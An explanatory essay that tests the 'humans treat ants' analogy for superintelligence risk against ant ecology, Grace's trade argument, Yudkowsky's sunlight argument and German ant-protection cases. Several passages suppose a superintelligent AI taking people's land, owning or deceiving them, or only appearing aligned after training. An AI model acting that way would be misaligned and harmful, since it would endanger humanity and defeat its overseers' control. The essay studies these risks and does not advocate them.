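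Another memoir is set in vast laboratories on Mars. The humans are taking over planet after planet to protect the ants on Earth from new diseases, meteorites and eventually the ageing sun. The anthill is sacred and the humans must not change anything about it, so the ants are safe but can never go anywhere. Conitzer wonders whether the ants might have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different anthills.

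In the last memoir, the humans try to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides, after some controversy, that certain ants would like to travel near the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that this question has an answer, because ants that understood relativity would no longer be much like ants. The Council could maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but that would be the humans' idea of a good life for ants rather than the ants' own.

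Conitzer concludes that if an AI were as far beyond us as we are beyond ants, even a willing one would be very hard to instruct well, because its best options would be things we have no concepts for. This problem is different from the one Hawking described, and less serious in one respect, since the ants in the Mars memoir miss out on a great deal but survive. The instruction "Keep us alive" may be a poor guide to everything a superintelligence could do for people, but it would rule out the outcome Hawking and Musk warned about, provided the AI understood it as we do.

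Many talented researchers work on methods that would fall short across such a gap, and Conitzer suspects that many of them have a smaller gap in mind, sometimes without realising it. They may expect an AI that is smarter than people in every way, but whose reasoning people could still follow with a lot of effort and help. Conitzer finds this hard to believe, given how recently humans appeared and how poorly they still understand quantum physics.

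He thinks it more realistic that an AI could be vastly better than people at some things and worse at others. For instance, it might suddenly release an organism that kills everyone, even though it could not develop a truly new scientific theory or keep itself running for more than a year. Methods researchers are working on now might prevent such a release. Such an AI could be as deadly to people as a dam is to ants without being as far above people as the analogy suggests.

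## Does the way people treat ants support the conclusion?

Hawking's and Musk's stories both end with a ruined anthill, but most anthills are never in the path of a dam or a road. People have cleared land for thousands of years, and ants still live almost everywhere. If a superintelligence treated people the way people treat ants, some people might lose their homes while humanity as a whole survived.

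### Ants are still everywhere

*The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss et al., 2022) estimates that about 20 quadrillion ants, give or take 5 quadrillion, are alive at any one time, or roughly 2.5 million for every person. Ants contain more carbon than all wild birds and mammals combined, and about a fifth as much as all humans.

Schultheiss and colleagues got this figure by pooling 489 studies. They used samples of fallen leaves to work out the number of ants per square metre in each type of landscape, then multiplied by area to get about 3 quadrillion ants foraging on the ground. The other 17 quadrillion live in trees or stay in their nests, and there is much less data on them. The total leaves out underground habitats and the northern forests, so the true number is probably higher.

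Liu, Sarnat and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic signatures indicate biodiversity loss in an endemic island ant fauna*, found that 79% of the ant species that live only in Fiji are in decline. The decline began after people arrived about 3,000 years ago and sped up in the last 300. A species' DNA carries traces of how large its population used to be, so the researchers could detect changes over time that a single count can't show. According to OIST's *Island ant communities show signs of 'insect apocalypse'*, they sequenced DNA from thousands of museum specimens and found that species people had recently brought to the islands were booming.

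The ant species that cope worst with disturbed habitats tended to decline, which suggests land use as a cause. But the researchers can't pinpoint the cause, according to the University of Maryland's *New Study Shows Island Ant Communities in Sharp Decline*.

So ants as a group can do well while many kinds of ant do badly. Biologists have named more than 15,700 species and subspecies of ants, whereas humanity is a single species. If a superintelligence wiped out humanity but left the monkeys alone, primates as a group would still have survived.

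It is also unclear what human loss corresponds to the loss of one anthill. Flooding a nest of a million ants kills one in every 20 billion of the world's ants, and the same share of humanity is less than one person. But a nest is a community with its own queen and nurseries, so losing one might be more like losing a city.

People leave most ants alone because they have no use for most of the ground that ants live in, but a superintelligence might have a use for nearly all of it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) replied to people who expect AI to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. One of his points was that a few AIs with modest goals would not stop others from having larger ones. He wrote that some people stop working once they have earned a million dollars, but that this "doesn't prevent Elon Musk from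 existing".

The survival of ants is reassuring only if a superintelligence would want about as little of the Earth as people have wanted so far, and nobody knows how much it would want.

### Would people trade with ants?

Some people expect a powerful AI to trade with humanity instead of killing it. A common reply is that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), writing on the blog of the research group AI Impacts, took this reply literally and asked why we don't.

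Grace disagrees with the usual explanation, which is that ants are so weak that they have nothing people couldn't simply take. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, chase pests off crops, or look for smoke inside walls. People can't get these services by force, and killing the ants would get people only some dirt and a few crumbs.

Grace also estimated what it might cost to pay ants for work. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3 if the food is sugar. She raised this to $5 because the ants might want more than bare subsistence. She guessed that a colony of meat ants could strip a 1.5-kilogram animal carcass in three weeks, or about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than that, so the colony could clean the floor for about $5 a day.

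This is a very rough estimate, and Grace doesn't say how many ants it takes to strip the carcass. But she estimates that light cleaning by a person costs around $35 an hour, so the ants could need several times as much sugar and still be cheap.

Grace concludes that people don't make deals with ants because they can't communicate with them. People can't explain a job to ants or offer them payment, and an ant may not be able to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. Even a very simple deal would help both sides. If ants understood that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house, people would put out the honey rather than go to the trouble of killing them. An AI can talk to people, so this obstacle would not apply.

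Some of Grace's readers thought she overestimated what language could do. An ant that could talk would still not know what a cafeteria was, or why the floor had to be clean by noon. People might have a similar problem if an AI's projects depended on ideas they couldn't grasp. Grace had anticipated this objection and replied that "go over there and we won't kill you" needs no difficult ideas. Her reply works well for deals in which people only have to move, but less well for the skilled jobs that would make people worth keeping.

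Other readers pointed to animals that people can communicate with. A dog understands much of what its owner wants, but nobody negotiates with it. The owner decides what it eats and where it lives, and breeders produce more obedient dogs if the existing ones aren't obedient enough. Beekeepers take bees' honey and replace it with cheap syrup. People can also signal to ants in a crude way, which they use mainly to trick them into eating poison.

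Communication makes trade possible, but the stronger party may still prefer to own or deceive the weaker one. Being kept like a dog would be much better than being drowned like ants in a flooded anthill, and some people who worry about AI would regard it as a fairly good outcome.

Grace also acknowledges a limit to her argument. Ants can do many things that people can't, whereas an AI will probably eventually be able to do everything people do. People would then be less useful to it than talking ants would be to us. She thinks AI might reach that point some time after it becomes very powerful, which would leave people with niche jobs for a while.

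People might use that time to bargain, offering an AI their help while it still needed them in return for a promise of a small share of the world later. But they would need a way to tell whether it meant to keep the promise, and anyone who could check that reliably would already have solved much of the alignment problem.

### Land and sunlight

According to the economic law of comparative advantage, the weaker party can gain from trade even if it is worse at everything. Yudkowsky explains this with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia is faster at making both. It needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Without trade, Freedonia works for 26 hours and Sylvania for 50. If Sylvania makes only hot dogs and swaps 15 of them for 30 of Freedonia's buns, Freedonia's hours fall to 25 and Sylvania's to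 45.

But the law only covers the choice between trading and leaving each other alone. Freedonia might do better still by taking Sylvania's land. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which could still pull things after cars arrived. Their work was not always worth the hay they ate, and some owners sent them to glue factories.

Suppose a person's work is worth $50 a day to an AI after wages, and the AI could earn $80 a day by covering the person's farmland with solar panels. The AI gains more from trading with the person than from ignoring them, but it gains most from taking the land. In the terms used for the dam planner, trade has cut *c*, the cost of sparing the weaker party, from $80 to $30. An AI that placed no value on the person (a *w* of zero) would still take the land.

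Yudkowsky argues that an AI's enormous resources would not change this. He imagines a superintelligence surrounding the Sun with solar collectors to catch all its light. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky, so the AI would give up that share of its energy if it left a hole for sunlight to reach Earth. The same share of French luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18. Arnault could easily afford to send you that amount, but that is not a reason to expect him to do so.

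A commenter on the post objected that Arnault has given large sums to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another estimated his gifts at about $100 million, which is more than a million times $77. Yudkowsky's narrower point was that a rich agent won't give up even a tiny part of its wealth for a goal it has no interest in. This is true, but Arnault is a poor example because he evidently has some interest in other people.

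Someone else noted that people would be asking an AI to let them keep sunlight they already have, and thought Arnault would be more likely to grant that kind of request than to give a stranger money. The same is probably true of most people. But people feel that taking something is worse than not giving it, and an AI might not feel that way.

The best case for trade uses mosquitoes instead of ants. People would gladly give mosquitoes stored cattle blood if they stopped biting in return, and both species would benefit. Eradicating mosquitoes would be very difficult and could damage the environment, so even someone who cared nothing for them would choose the deal if it were the cheaper way to stop the bites. The deal is impossible only because mosquitoes can't make agreements. On this view, a huge advantage in power doesn't lead to extermination by itself, and anyone who predicts extermination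 has to show that killing would take fewer resources than trading. Better technology doesn't settle which option is cheaper, since it might lower the cost of stored blood as fast as the cost of eradication.

This is right about power, and it corrects a common mistake in using the ant analogy. But eradication is a single expense, while the blood must be supplied indefinitely. At an interest rate of 5%, paying $1 billion a year forever costs as much as paying $20 billion now. A patient AI would use a lower discount rate, which would make a permanent arrangement look even more expensive.

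Mosquitoes also use very little that people want, so they would only have to stop biting for people to leave them alone. Humans use farmland, water and electricity, and an AI would weigh keeping us against whatever else it could do with those resources. The mosquito deal is therefore a better guide to an early AI, which would still need people to run its power stations, than to one that had its own factories and was short of land.

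### Ants did not design people

Ants also had no say in what people care about. Suppose they had arranged for people to find them as lovable as puppies, and for hurting one to feel like touching a hot stove. People would still kill a few ants when they really had to, but they would not do it just to build an ordinary dam. Humans do get to shape the AI they build, which gives them a chance to make it care about them.

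One reply is that a superintelligence would be too far above us to care who had made it. If ants spelled out a plea for mercy on the pavement, people would be amazed for a few weeks and then go on much as before. But a plea only gives people information, whereas the ants in the example had changed what people want. An AI that cared about humans could examine that care and find it odd, but it would still have to use its existing values to decide whether to keep it. Most parents would refuse a pill that made them stop loving their children, even if they knew that evolution had produced that love.

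The objection is therefore strong if training works. Optimists note that today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and often respond with what looks like empathy, so developers are not starting with a completely alien mind. Pessimists answer that it is hard to train a system to do something without also rewarding it for convincing people that it has.

Dog breeding is probably the closest real case, because people shaped another animal's mind and got fairly reliable affection. But breeders had thousands of years of trial and error, and a badly bred dog could injure people but not take control of society. Developers may have far fewer chances to correct a superintelligence.

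Designing AI also has a drawback for humans, because AI companies deliberately train their systems to keep going when a task is difficult, whereas ants did nothing to make humans ambitious.

### People who spare ants

Some real people resemble the planner who would pay $300, but not $500, to save a nest. In *Killing the ants* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that he and his housemates did not want to kill the ants in their bathrooms and basement. They waited for weeks, hoping that the ants would leave when the rain stopped. His girlfriend put down red pepper, but the ants walked straight through it. They got into the kitchen drawers and then the beds.

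The housemates worried that borax bait, which ants carry home to the colony, would kill slowly. They thought crushing the ants might be kinder but would take longer and be less likely to work. They eventually put out the bait, though not all of them agreed, and the ants disappeared from the kitchen.

These people gave the ants' interests some weight, and even discussed which death would be less cruel, but the ants lived only a few weeks longer as a result. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post distinguished this kind of "caring a little" from "caring enough". Another commenter had brought up the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that a superintelligence might care a little about what happens to people. The reply was that an AI willing to pay $1 for your survival would not save you if it was taking the Earth apart for materials, because air and food would then cost far more than $1.

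Carlsmith also noticed how little attention he had given the ants. He had agreed to a plan, someone else had put out the bait, and most of the ants died out of sight. He compares this to washing sheets, which kills large numbers of dust mites. People start washing their sheets before they know about the mites, and they rarely reconsider the habit when they find out. An AI might likewise have some concern for people but never apply it to a routine it had adopted for other reasons.

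Ants have fared better where the law protects them. Germany gives certain ant species special protection, and people may not kill them or destroy the places where they breed and rest, according to LUBW, the environment agency of the state of Baden-Württemberg. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Verordnung zum Schutz wild lebender Tier- und Pflanzenarten* (2005), the national regulation on protected species, also bans killing them with poisoned bait, the method Carlsmith's household used. Authorities can make exceptions to prevent serious economic damage, provided the population as a whole doesn't suffer.

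One of these species is a red wood ant, *Formica polyctena*. In September 2025, a single nest was delaying a new Berlin district of 2,500 flats until the following spring, according to Berlinboxx's *Ameisennest blockiert Neubausiedlung* (2025). The developer had already had to move 993 lizards and had applied for permission to move the ants too.

Moving a nest takes some care. A leaflet from Schwandorf, in Bavaria, recommends choosing a light-filled wood with no rival wood ants, building sugar or bee food into the new nest, and then pouring a ring of fine sugar around it. People who move nests this way know what ants need, unlike the well-meaning humans in Conitzer's stories.

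Musk's own company, Tesla, planned to do the same in February 2020, when it was clearing 92 hectares of forest for a car factory at Grünheide, near Berlin. The Local's *Bats, birds and ants evicted for new Tesla plant near Berlin* (2020) summarised German press reports that numerous ant colonies would be dug out with "shovels and little diggers" and taken elsewhere. Clean Energy Wire's *Tesla searches for bats and resettles ants in preparation for German gigafactory* also reported that Tesla had included resettling the ants in a published list of environmental measures. These articles describe the plan but don't report how the ants fared. Seven months later, Musk again told an interviewer that people roll over an anthill that is in the way of a road.

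The Tesla case doesn't show that the company cared about ants, since the newspaper Tagesspiegel wrote that it would "have to" move them. A builder who doesn't care about ants may still spare them if other people do care and can stop the project. Humans could hope for similar protection from a superintelligence only if someone strong enough to restrain it, such as a government or other AIs, was on their side.

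The German cases also show a limit to Yudkowsky's argument about wealth. Once an agent has even a slight reason to spare people, its wealth matters a great deal, because sparing them takes a smaller share of its resources. Moving some ants is a tiny part of the cost of a car factory, while Carlsmith's household had run out of easy ways to deal with its ants. A superintelligence with the resources of a solar system might need to care about us only very slightly, as long as it cared about keeping us alive and well, and not just about having some humans around.
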